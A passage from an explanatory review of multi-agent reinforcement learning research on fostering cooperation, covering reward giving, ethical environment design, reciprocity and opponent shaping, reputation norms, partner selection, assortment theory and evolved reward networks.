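4. Each agent adjusts its second network to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a cost for what it gave.

The fourth step matters because a reward from another agent changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. When the researchers gave agents a "give reward" action and trained them in the usual way, the results varied greatly from run to run. Agents with the second network came close to full cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Escape Room, one player must lose 1 point by pulling a lever before the other can leave and gain 10. Pairs with the second network came close to the best possible total of 9, while ordinary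 learners ended up with negative totals. In a two-player Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards.

The designers never rewarded cleaning. They let agents give each other reward, with an upper limit of 2 or 3 points, high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating, and the agents learned which behavior to reward. This arrangement resembles an institution, but the rewards go directly into the signal that the recipient learns from, and the recipient cannot refuse them. If the agents had handed over apples instead, the transfers would have been ordinary events in the environment.

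The method also does not guarantee fairness. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and the paying agent defected. The researchers leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others.

**"Ethical environments".** Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, a group based in Barcelona, describe their approach as environment-centred. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, they want to build environments in which any agent learns to act on a chosen moral value, whatever algorithm its developers use. Their example is beneficence in a version of the game Gathering, where five agents each need 40 apples to survive. Some agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick an apple and the others in only 15%, and any agent can put apples into a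 donation box or take them out.

The agents score 1 for collecting an apple and lose 1 for donating one. The designers add an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating when an agent has more than it needs, and −1 for taking from the box when it already has enough. They multiply this reward by a weight w, and search automatically for the smallest w that makes the agents behave about as ethically as agents trained to put the ethical reward first. Larger weights reduced the agents' own returns and added little ethical benefit.

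The search chose a weight of 2.5 for a world with few efficient agents and about 1.72 for one with many. With these weights, all five agents survived in 100% and 98% of runs, compared with 10% and 66% when the weight was zero. In a companion paper, *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) used a similar game and found a weight of 2.6, which raised the share of runs in which all agents survived from 0% to 100%. They note that their method, unlike an earlier one for small worlds, has no theoretical guarantee.

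Much of this follows from the reward arithmetic. An agent with enough apples gets 1 point for picking and keeping another. If it donates the apple, it gets 1 − 1 + 0.7w, which is 1.75 at a weight of 2.5 and about 1.20 at 1.72. Donating beats keeping once w exceeds about 1.43. The donation box was also there when the weight was zero, so the improvement came from rewarding agents for using it. Despite the name, this is reward specification, and the designers had to decide in advance which acts were good.

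### Is there a real distinction?

A sceptic can object that designing an environment is just a roundabout way of setting rewards, because every environment determines what each course of action is worth. The sharing calculation supports this objection. A developer could add 40% of the partner's payoff to an agent's score and take away 40% of its own, or build a world where a levy moves 40% of each player's apples to the other. The learning algorithm receives the same numbers either way. Willis and colleagues present sharing as a contract that self-interested agents might choose to sign, much as villagers might agree to divide part of the wood they cut, so a change of reward can also be seen as an institution.

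The sceptic can add that designers always have to choose a measure of success. Ngo's foraging agents need a reward for food, and Softmax gives its teams a collective score. Selection needs a measure too, because somebody has to decide which agents to copy. If the agents with the most apples are copied, the apple count works as a reward.

Critics are right that no set of training conditions is free of incentives, but supporters can reply that designers still differ in what they have to write down. Writing the Barcelona reward required knowing that donating is good only above the survival threshold and that taking is wrong only for an agent with enough. None of that would help someone write a reward for a polluted river. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want to test their method elsewhere, but say this first requires building more environments with ethical objectives. By contrast, a designer who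 limits Commons Harvest to four agents needs to know only that overharvesting hurts the harvester more in a small group, and the agents find out which behaviour suits them.

Some changes of reward also have this advantage. When agents shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, although nobody had rewarded cleaning. Specifying the reward and designing the environment are therefore more accurately seen as two ends of a scale. At one end, designers reward particular acts, as in the donation game. Further along, they specify whose payoffs count and by how much, as with reward sharing and inequity aversion. At the other end, they set only the group size, how agents are matched or the length of the game, without changing how each agent is scored.

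Changing only the environment has a practical advantage when agents belong to different owners, who are unlikely to accept a shared reward. A marketplace operator can decide who trades with whom and which records are public, but usually cannot change the objectives of its users' agents.

Designers give up control over the outcome. Repeated play can have infinitely many equilibria, and selfish agents that can punish others may punish cooperators. Designers may even have difficulty telling what game they have built. Willis and colleagues tested a third environment, in which agents eat mushrooms that benefit either the eater or the group. Selfish agents were generally better off cooperating, even though the environment looked like a social dilemma, and sharing rewards did not help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the ones that benefit everybody gains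 in the long run as its co-players eat the new ones.

The conditions also don't determine whom the agents will be considerate towards, or whether they will stay considerate when the conditions change. Designers therefore still need a description of good behaviour to test the finished agents against. As in Cannell's simboxes, the agents never receive the test results, so they cannot adapt to the test. But if designers try a hundred environments and keep the one whose agents score best, they are themselves optimising for the test, and any flaw in it will influence which agents they end up with.

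## Reciprocity: cooperating because of what the partner will do

Selfish agents have a reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can then respond to how the other behaved. In direct reciprocity, an agent answers a partner's cooperation with cooperation and its defection with defection. In indirect reciprocity, agents respond to how a partner treated others, which they usually learn from its reputation. Neither requires changing anyone's reward, but both depend on how long agents interact and what they can find out about each other, two things that designers can control through the environment.

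### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Suppose two players play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and after every round there is a chance δ that they play another. A payoff one round ahead then counts δ times as much as a payoff now, so δ plays the same role as the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning. A player who gets 1 point every round can expect 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) points in total.

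The harshest way to reciprocate is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. The player cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. Its partner can choose between:

- cooperating throughout, for 3/(1 − δ)
- defecting, for 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average.

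Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A partner can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, which scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²) in total. Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²). This simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, an average of three rounds. Deterring alternating defection requires a higher δ than deterring constant defection, which beats steady cooperation only when δ is below 1/2.

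| Chance of another round | Cooperate with tit-for-tat | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments in which strategies designed by people played the repeated game against each other. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the results suggested that tit-for-tat is remarkably robust against a wide range of such strategies. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, because it defects only after the partner has. It does well overall because it earns 3 points a round with every partner that keeps cooperating.

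Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large δ is. A player who cooperates with a constant defector gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and changes nothing in later rounds. A game with no fixed end has infinitely many equilibria, a result known as the folk theorem. The thresholds therefore show when established cooperation can last, but not whether learners will reach it.

### Why independent learners miss it

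Independent learners usually don't learn to reciprocate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of them in a repeated dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. Each player lost 1 point per round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator lost 3 and its exploiter lost nothing. With these payoffs, both thresholds for stable cooperation are 1/2, well below the discount factor. The policies could also express tit-for-tat, since each had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Yet over 50 training runs the learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the score for constant defection.

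The problem starts because an untrained agent with random parameters does not consistently punish defection, so its partner earns more by defecting. Both agents learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate, and from then on an agent that tries cooperating only loses points. Exploiting a partner lowers an agent's later reward, because the partner learns from it and cooperates less. But an independent learner ignores this effect because it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment when it updates its policy.

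Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, notes that an agent learns to cooperate when it trains against a fixed tit-for-tat player. But when a group of agents starts learning together, none of them plays tit-for-tat yet.

### Learning rules that anticipate the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues' solution, known as LOLA, builds the delayed cost into the learning rule. An independent learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given the settings of its own policy, θ₁, and of its partner's policy, θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

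V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the agent treats it. The agent's update therefore gains an extra term, which multiplies two quantities: how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and how the agent's own policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains when its partner cooperates more, and the partner learns to cooperate more if cooperation gets a better response than defection. The extra term therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity.

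Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% and averaged −1.06 per round. Independent learners did so with a probability of 20.8% and averaged −1.98, which reflects little cooperation. When the agents had to estimate the effects of their policies from sampled games, LOLA's probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% and its average score to −1.17.

LOLA agents also played Coin Game, a grid world where a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Any coin earns 1 point, but collecting one of the other agent's colour takes 2 points from that agent. Independent learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to their partner's network parameters. When agents had to infer the parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above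 the 50% that indiscriminate collecting would give.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt itself. In the Chicken Game, for example, two players drive towards each other and both lose 100 points if neither swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each tried to force the other to give way.

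### The same power can extort

LOLA belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate how a co-player learns. This definition does not favour cooperation. Lu and colleagues developed a stronger method, M-FOS, that does not need access to the partner's network or learning rule. It treats each episode as a single move in a larger game. After every episode, the partner updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS chooses a new policy to increase its own total reward over 100 episodes. It can therefore accept a loss now to influence the partner's policy many episodes later.

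They matched the methods against each other with the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used:

| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner and independent learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and independent learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and independent learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
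| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

An agent that always defects never averages less than −2, so the independent learner would have done better if it had stopped learning once it settled on defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between defecting and a milder form of exploitation, and the learner never caught up. The win over LOLA is less robust than the table suggests, because the researchers reported the better of two ways of training M-FOS. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

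When M-FOS played a partner that could see its next policy and compute the best reply, it learned something close to extortion, a strategy that the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only most of the time. The partner's best reply is still to cooperate, although the extortioner benefits more. M-FOS averaged −0.71, more than mutual cooperation would have given it.

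Two M-FOS agents cooperate, but only after training in which their partners start as independent learners and gradually become other M-FOS agents. Fair cooperation therefore depended on the two sides being about equally good at influencing each other. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's account, M-FOS stopped extorting weaker learners only when its reward became the average of all players' rewards, so the solution again depended on specifying the reward. The article also suggests that agents could detect extortion and refuse to deal with the extortioner, or report it to a trusted authority. Some people resist extortion by harming both themselves and the extortioner until it relents, but the learners that M-FOS exploited did not discover this strategy.

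### Training with varied partners

Opponent shaping relies on a special learning method. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, mostly at Google, obtained a similar effect through population design in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents used a neural network that takes in the whole history of the current game, so it can adapt to a partner within the game without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Each learner played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against simple partners that reacted only to the previous round, according to five randomly chosen probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

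The agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs, with two training algorithms. Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers removed the simple partners. It also collapsed when they told each agent at the start either the simple partner's exact strategy or that it was facing another learner, so the agent no longer had to work this out from its partner's behaviour.

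Weis and colleagues explain the result by testing its parts separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random simple partners. It learned to identify a partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, since a partner that adapts quickly to whatever pays can be steered into cooperating on unfair terms.
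3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then, through updates to the weights, from game to game.

In the full experiment, each agent can steer its partners and be steered by them, and this mutual pressure produces cooperation. This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of training partners can replace a special learning rule, without changing any rewards. The designer does not set cooperation as the goal or write any cooperative strategies into the population, since the simple partners are random.

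The result has limits. With the more standard of the two algorithms, extortioners that had begun to cooperate in the third step went back to defecting in some runs. The agents also defected heavily against simple partners that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. Every game had exactly 100 rounds. In theory, agents that know which round is last will defect in it, and then in each round before it. The researchers say a fixed length is good enough only because their networks are small, and a more capable agent might learn to count the rounds. The researchers suggest the approach could scale to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied behaviour, but this experiment used small networks in a single game with two moves.

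### Randomized uncertain social preferences

Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, had similarly reasoned that a learner facing constant defectors in half of its games and tit-for-tat players in the other half should learn to follow its partner's lead. But selfish learners that train together all end up defecting, so none meets a varied set of partners. Baker's method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), creates this variety by changing how much agents care about each other from one episode to the next. He did not want to train agents that always cooperate, because they would not meet a defector until after release.

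At the start of each episode, the program divides the agents into random groups, and an agent can end up alone. Within a group, each agent's reward becomes a weighted average of the members' rewards. The weights are random, so a teammate's reward may count more for an agent than its own, and two teammates may give each other's rewards different weights.

Each agent receives only a noisy estimate of each of these weights, along with a number for how noisy the estimate is. The noise differs between agents, so one partner may know almost exactly how the two are related while the other can only guess. Neither can see the other's estimate or uncertainty.

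Baker's payoffs show why this favours reciprocity. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 0, and exploitation pays 4 to the defector and −2 to the cooperator. If a partner's reward makes up a share s of an agent's total, then against a cooperator the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 4 − 6s for defecting. Against a defector it gets −2 + 6s for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In both cases cooperation is better in a single round when s is above 1/3 and worse when it is below. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner's share is high or low can learn about it from the partner's behaviour, so responding to that behaviour becomes useful.

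After training, Baker tested the agents in the original game, where they shared no rewards and could observe this with complete certainty. This was one of many situations possible in training, so it was not completely new to them. Each training round had a 10% chance of being the last, while the test games lasted ten rounds.

Agents with ordinary selfish rewards defected throughout. Agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when the maximum uncertainty was higher. They were also hard to exploit, since they defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. In one comparison, a difference of a single defection was enough to call a policy reciprocal, but agents never met even this low bar when teammates shared rewards equally and knew all the relationships.

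Baker then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- When both agents received the same noisy estimate, they ended up defecting.
- When they received different estimates but the same level of uncertainty, they cooperated, but often also with a partner that always defected.
- When they never played against older versions of themselves, reciprocity was much less stable. In the standard method each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an old version.

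Three-player games tested indirect reciprocity. In each round, two agents played while the third watched. In one test, a trained agent only watched until the last round, when it played either a constant cooperator or a constant defector. It defected far more often against the defector. Selfish agents, and agents trained without uncertainty, never learned to do this. In a second test, an agent built a relationship with one partner before choosing how to treat that partner and a known defector. Agents cooperated more often with the familiar partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but only if they had trained heavily against old versions of agents.

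In the game Prisoner's Buddy, five players each choose a partner. Two players who choose each other get 2 points each. If a player's choice is not returned, it loses 2 points and the player it chose gets 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and averaged zero, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode.

In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents need food that can support only two. When the agents were selfish, each died about equally often. With RUSP, the group earned more reward in total, but two agents learned to keep the third away from the food, and in some settings up to 90% of the deaths fell on a single agent. Agents trained in fixed teams of two controlled the food better than the RUSP agents. Training in Oasis took about 3.8 million episodes per 1,000 rounds. Baker writes that RUSP is not "a silver bullet" and leaves larger groups to future work.

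By the test of whether an agent would score the same for the same events, the method changes the original game's objectives during training, because an agent's score then also depends on randomly drawn weights. Baker instead calls the method an augmentation of the environment that leaves those objectives intact. As with reward sharing, the changed scoring makes the method impractical among competing owners, though one company could do all the training itself.

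Yet the method doesn't reward cooperation as such. The designer doesn't decide which acts are good or how much agents should value each other. The weights agents place on each other's rewards are random and sometimes selfish, and the original rewards apply at test time. The experiments also suggest that differences in what agents know, a feature of the environment, matter, because agents with shared rewards but identical information defected. RUSP therefore relies on both altered rewards and the environment, and how much each contributes depends on the game. In the river and orchard games Cleanup and Harvest, random reward sharing was enough and uncertainty made no difference.

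### Public reputation

Agents in a large population may never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot rely on direct reciprocity. They can use a public record of past behaviour instead. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), each agent plays single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and sees both its own reputation and its partner's. A central rule, called a social norm, then labels each player good or bad based on what it did and to whom.

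The paper is a short report on a doctoral project at the University of Amsterdam, presented at the AAMAS conference. It compares several norms in a population of 500 learners that use Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The label an agent earns depends on the norm:

| Norm | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good | Population learns to |
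|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperate |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperate |
| Image Score | bad | bad | good | good | defect |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good | defect |

The two successful norms let an agent punish a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under Image Score, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets the same bad label as the defector, which discourages punishment. Under Shunning, any agent that meets a bad partner is labeled bad whatever it does, so bad labels spread and good ones become hard to earn.

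Even a suitable norm does not guarantee cooperation. Learners that cooperate only with good partners compete with learners that always defect. Cooperation spreads quickly once enough learners cooperate with good partners, and Stern Judging requires fewer of them than Simple Standing. Whether the population reaches this threshold also depends on the learning algorithm. Chiva Gil found that variants with more randomness in their updates did better, as did variants that adjust for how often an agent has tried each action.

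This partly answers a more pessimistic finding from *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024). Independent Q-learners cooperated less on average, and when cooperation brought only small benefits, they needed some cooperative agents from the start. Chiva Gil attributes such results largely to the choice of algorithm and to how the agents represent their situation. The new results are preliminary and depend on a central authority that sees every action and labels it correctly. Chiva Gil plans to test reputation that spreads through gossip, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

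Reputation can also influence whom an agent learns from. In the model in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation changes how much weight agents give to information from others, which promotes cooperation without directly rewarding cooperative acts.

### Choosing one's partner

Reputation matters more when agents can use it to choose whom to deal with. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave selfish Q-learners this choice. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last action and picked one agent to play a single round with, who could not refuse. The only rewards were the dilemma's payoffs, which were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when they met.

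With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice, the 14 runs went through four phases:

1. Agents had not yet learned to choose well, so they gained nothing from a good record and almost all defected.
2. From about episode 2,500 they sought out partners that had just cooperated and exploited them. But cooperators were now in demand and played more often, which gave them more chances to earn.
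3. From about episode 5,000 agents learned to retaliate. More of them played tit-for-tat, and an apparent cooperator was increasingly likely to hit back.
4. After about episode 15,000 most agents played something like tit-for-tat, and cooperation was stable.

Partner choice helped the exploiters at first, so someone who stopped the experiment before the second phase would have concluded that partner choice makes things worse. The population also had trouble reaching the cooperative phase when agents did little random exploration. When they explored a lot, it got there faster but cooperated less overall.

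Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 agents choose partners and varied how many of a partner's past actions they saw, and whether they also saw who the partner was. Without identities, seeing one, five or ten past actions made no significant difference to mutual cooperation. With identities and only one past action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. The researchers explain that defectors could then pick out the agents that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate. With identities and five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50% and was no longer clearly different from the runs without identities.

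## Selection and assortment: who meets whom and who is copied

Partner choice helps cooperators because it lets them meet each other more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment, and it can make cooperation spread even among organisms that cannot learn, remember a partner or plan ahead. It works together with selection, in which successful types leave more copies than unsuccessful ones. Developers who train a population of AI agents control both. They can copy a neural network, a reward function or, in experiments with generations of language-model agents, a written strategy.

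### Hamilton's rule

Suppose an animal can help another in a way that lowers its own reproduction by c and raises the recipient's by b. If animals in a well-mixed population help whoever is nearby, a gene for helping dies out, because only carriers lose c, while carriers and non-carriers benefit equally from the help.

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out what changes when animals help their relatives. A gene for helping spreads when

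r × b > c

Here r is relatedness, the probability that the recipient has the same gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so for the gene to spread, help that lowers the helper's fitness by 1 must raise a sibling's by more than 2 or a cousin's by more than 8. The animals need not know any of this, because the gene spreads when enough of the benefit goes to others that carry it.

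The same rule holds without any family ties. Suppose that each individual meets its own type with probability r, for whatever reason, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share x are helpers. On average:

- a helper gains rb + (1 − r)xb − c
- a non-helper gains (1 − r)xb

The difference is rb − c, however many helpers there are. The biologists Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli built a general explanation of altruism on this idea in 2009, and Ngo took his example of evolved altruism from their model. In their account, helping evolves when helpers receive enough help from the individuals around them. Kinship is one way to bring that about, and limited movement is another. Indian meal moth larvae, which sometimes eat each other, became less cannibalistic when biologists let them evolve in surroundings that kept them from moving far.

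### Assortment in the prisoner's dilemma

The same calculation works for the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Let a be the probability that an agent meets its own type, and let x be the share of cooperators in the population, from which the agent otherwise draws a random partner. The average payoffs are:

- for a cooperator, 3a + (1 − a) × 3x
- for a defector, a + (1 − a)(1 + 4x)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the cooperator's lead, 3a − 1 − (1 − a)x. With random matching (a = 0), the lead is −1 − x, so cooperators always do worse. When cooperators are very rare (x near 0), they gain ground if a is above 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates (x near 1), the lead is about 4a − 2, so cooperators can keep defectors out only if a is above 1/2.

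Between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperators spread while they are rare and lose ground once they are common. The population settles where the two types do equally well, at x = (3a − 1)/(1 − a). At a = 0.4, that is one third cooperators:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 33% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 60% | 2.28 | 2.44 |

Hamilton's rule gives a single threshold because helping always lowers the helper's payoff by the same amount, c. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss depends on what the partner does, so there are two thresholds. Among defectors, a cooperator loses 1 by cooperating (0 instead of 1) and gains 3 if its partner also cooperates (3 instead of 0), so the threshold is 1/3. Among cooperators, an agent loses 2 by cooperating (3 instead of 5), and a defector gains 4 if its partner cooperates (5 instead of 1), so the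 threshold is 2/4, or 1/2.

A small amount of assortment may therefore achieve nothing. With these payoffs, a developer who raised a from 0 to 0.3 would still get a population of defectors. At 0.4, two thirds of the agents would still defect, and the average payoff would be 1.8 out of a possible 3.

Reciprocity has similar thresholds. In a 2006 article, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak collected five rules for the evolution of cooperation, each derived from a simplified model in which helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient a benefit b. The last column shows what each rule requires when b is three times c.

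| Mechanism | Helping can succeed when | If b = 3c |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness is above c/b | relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | the chance of another round is above c/b | chance above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | the chance of knowing a partner's reputation is above c/b | chance above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c is above the average number of neighbours | fewer than 3 neighbours |
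| Group selection | b/c is above 1 + n/m, where n is the largest group size and m the number of groups | n less than twice m |

The last two mechanisms depend on the structure of the population. Individuals either interact with only a few neighbours or compete in groups that split when they grow and replace other groups.

These results assume that an individual's type stays fixed for life. But a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour between rounds of copying, and even with assortment, defection is still the dominant choice in any single round of the game. So to produce cooperative learners, selection probably has to act on something that learning doesn't change, such as what the agents want.

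### Which preferences assortment favours

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) models how selection acts on preferences. Individuals from a large population meet in pairs, and each acts to maximise a utility function, which can be selfish, altruistic or anything else. But reproductive success depends only on the payoffs of the game, so a preference for generosity spreads only if the generous behaviour it produces brings in enough payoff.

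The model also assumes that individuals cannot see a partner's preferences or influence whom they meet. They do know how common each type is, and they choose the best response given those odds. The index σ measures assortment. It is the probability that a member of the established type meets its own type, minus the probability that a member of a very rare newcomer type meets the established type. It is 0 under random matching and 1/2 between siblings.

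Under these assumptions, selection favours what Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis*, whose utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the individual's payoff from choosing x when the partner chooses y. The second term, π(x, x), is the payoff it would get if the partner also chose x. The economists compare maximizing this term to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the individual is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 it ignores what its partner is likely to do.

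The theorem has two parts:

1. A population whose degree of morality equals the index of assortment (κ = σ) can resist any rare newcomers that behave differently, provided that its members always have a single best response to their own established behaviour.
2. If every possible behaviour has some type committed to it, newcomers can invade any population that settles on a single behaviour that a *homo moralis* with κ = σ would not settle on.

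Established individuals with κ = σ already behave in the way that would be best for a rare newcomer, given how often newcomers meet each other. A newcomer can therefore copy them but cannot do better. Under random matching, σ is 0, so by the theorem selection favours selfishness.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a population with κ up to 1/4 always defects, and one with κ of at least 2/3 always cooperates. Between these thresholds, each individual cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is about 43% at κ = 0.4. If individuals could not randomise, the thresholds would be closer together, at 1/3 and 1/2. Occasional defectors, for example, are harder to keep out of a fully cooperative population than constant defectors, because two occasional defectors rarely defect in the same round.

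The theorem suggests that the way a population is matched can influence agents' goals as well as their behaviour. An agent with these preferences and a high enough degree of morality would cooperate with a stranger in a single round, without any threat of retaliation. But moderate assortment produces only moderate morality. To get agents that care fully about the right thing to do, a developer would need σ close to 1, meaning that agents almost always meet their own type.

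The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. It shows which populations can resist newcomers but little about how a population would reach that state. It excludes partner choice, which produced the assortment in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments. It assumes that agents play best responses, which learning agents only approximate, and that their preferences are private, which would not hold for agents that could read each other's code.

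*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main result. The paper proposes a repair, but shows that the result fails again if populations can settle on mixed equilibria, in which individuals randomise, or on equilibria where the two partners act differently. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Altruists care about what their partner actually receives, while *homo moralis* considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The link between assortment and some kind of unselfish preference therefore seems better supported than the claim that the preference must be Kantian.

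### Evolving a reward function

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind tested a similar idea on learning agents. They used evolution to design part of the agents' reward. Each agent received its ordinary reward from the game plus an extra reward from a very small neural network, the reward network. The network's input was each player's recent rewards, with older rewards fading by 2.5% per step, so it could make an agent value or dislike the success of others.

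Agents learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the combined reward. On a slower time scale, the program copied the more successful agents or networks over the less successful ones and made small random changes. Unlike in biological evolution, agents inherited what their predecessors had learned as well as their settings.

Selection counted only the rewards from the game, not those from an agent's own reward network, so an agent could not get copied more by having a network that gave high rewards easily. Evolution's slow time scale also helps when consequences are delayed. An agent that strips an orchard gains now while the group loses later, and a learner has difficulty connecting the two. Evolution selects on the whole outcome, so it can favor reward networks that reward restraint immediately.

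The researchers drew groups of five agents from populations of 50 to play Cleanup and Harvest for 1,000 steps at a time. The agents could fine each other under the same rules as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. The researchers varied how agents were matched and whether each agent had its own reward network.

Under random matching, any agents could meet. Under assortative matchmaking, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, it treated agents that earned less than the group's average as more cooperative.

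When reward networks were individual, each agent had its own network, and the program selected both the agent's policy and its network by that agent's game rewards. When they were shared, all five players in an episode used the same network, drawn from a separate population. The program still selected policies by individual reward, but it selected the shared networks by the group's total reward.

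| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high in both games |
| Shared | Random | About as high as individual networks with assortative matching |

In Harvest, a group gets 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The best combinations matched the hand-designed inequity aversion from those earlier experiments.

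The failures closely match the theory. When agents had individual reward networks and met at random, an agent whose network made it clean the river collected fewer apples than the co-players who benefited from its work, so selection removed it. Assortative matching solves this problem because the cleaners' work then benefits other cleaners.

Assortative matching alone did not help, probably for the reason already given for fixed types. Cleaning got an agent better co-players only in later episodes, but the learning algorithm counted reward only within an episode. Even if selection favoured an agent that cleaned, learning would then train it to stop. The reward network preserved the motive to clean by changing what learning reinforced.

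Shared reward networks worked without a matchmaker, but they have assortment built in. A reward network was always grouped with copies of itself, so a was effectively 1. A network that made agents exploit their co-players would be installed in all five agents, and the whole group would do badly. Wang and colleagues compare a shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread or disappear depending on how well the groups that hold it do, separately from the success of any individual.

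The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple network was enough, which the researchers interpret as agents finding it rewarding when others are rewarded. In Harvest, two parts of the network developed large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents had to value others' success but also keep them from taking too many apples. A developer writing one rule for both games might have missed this difference.

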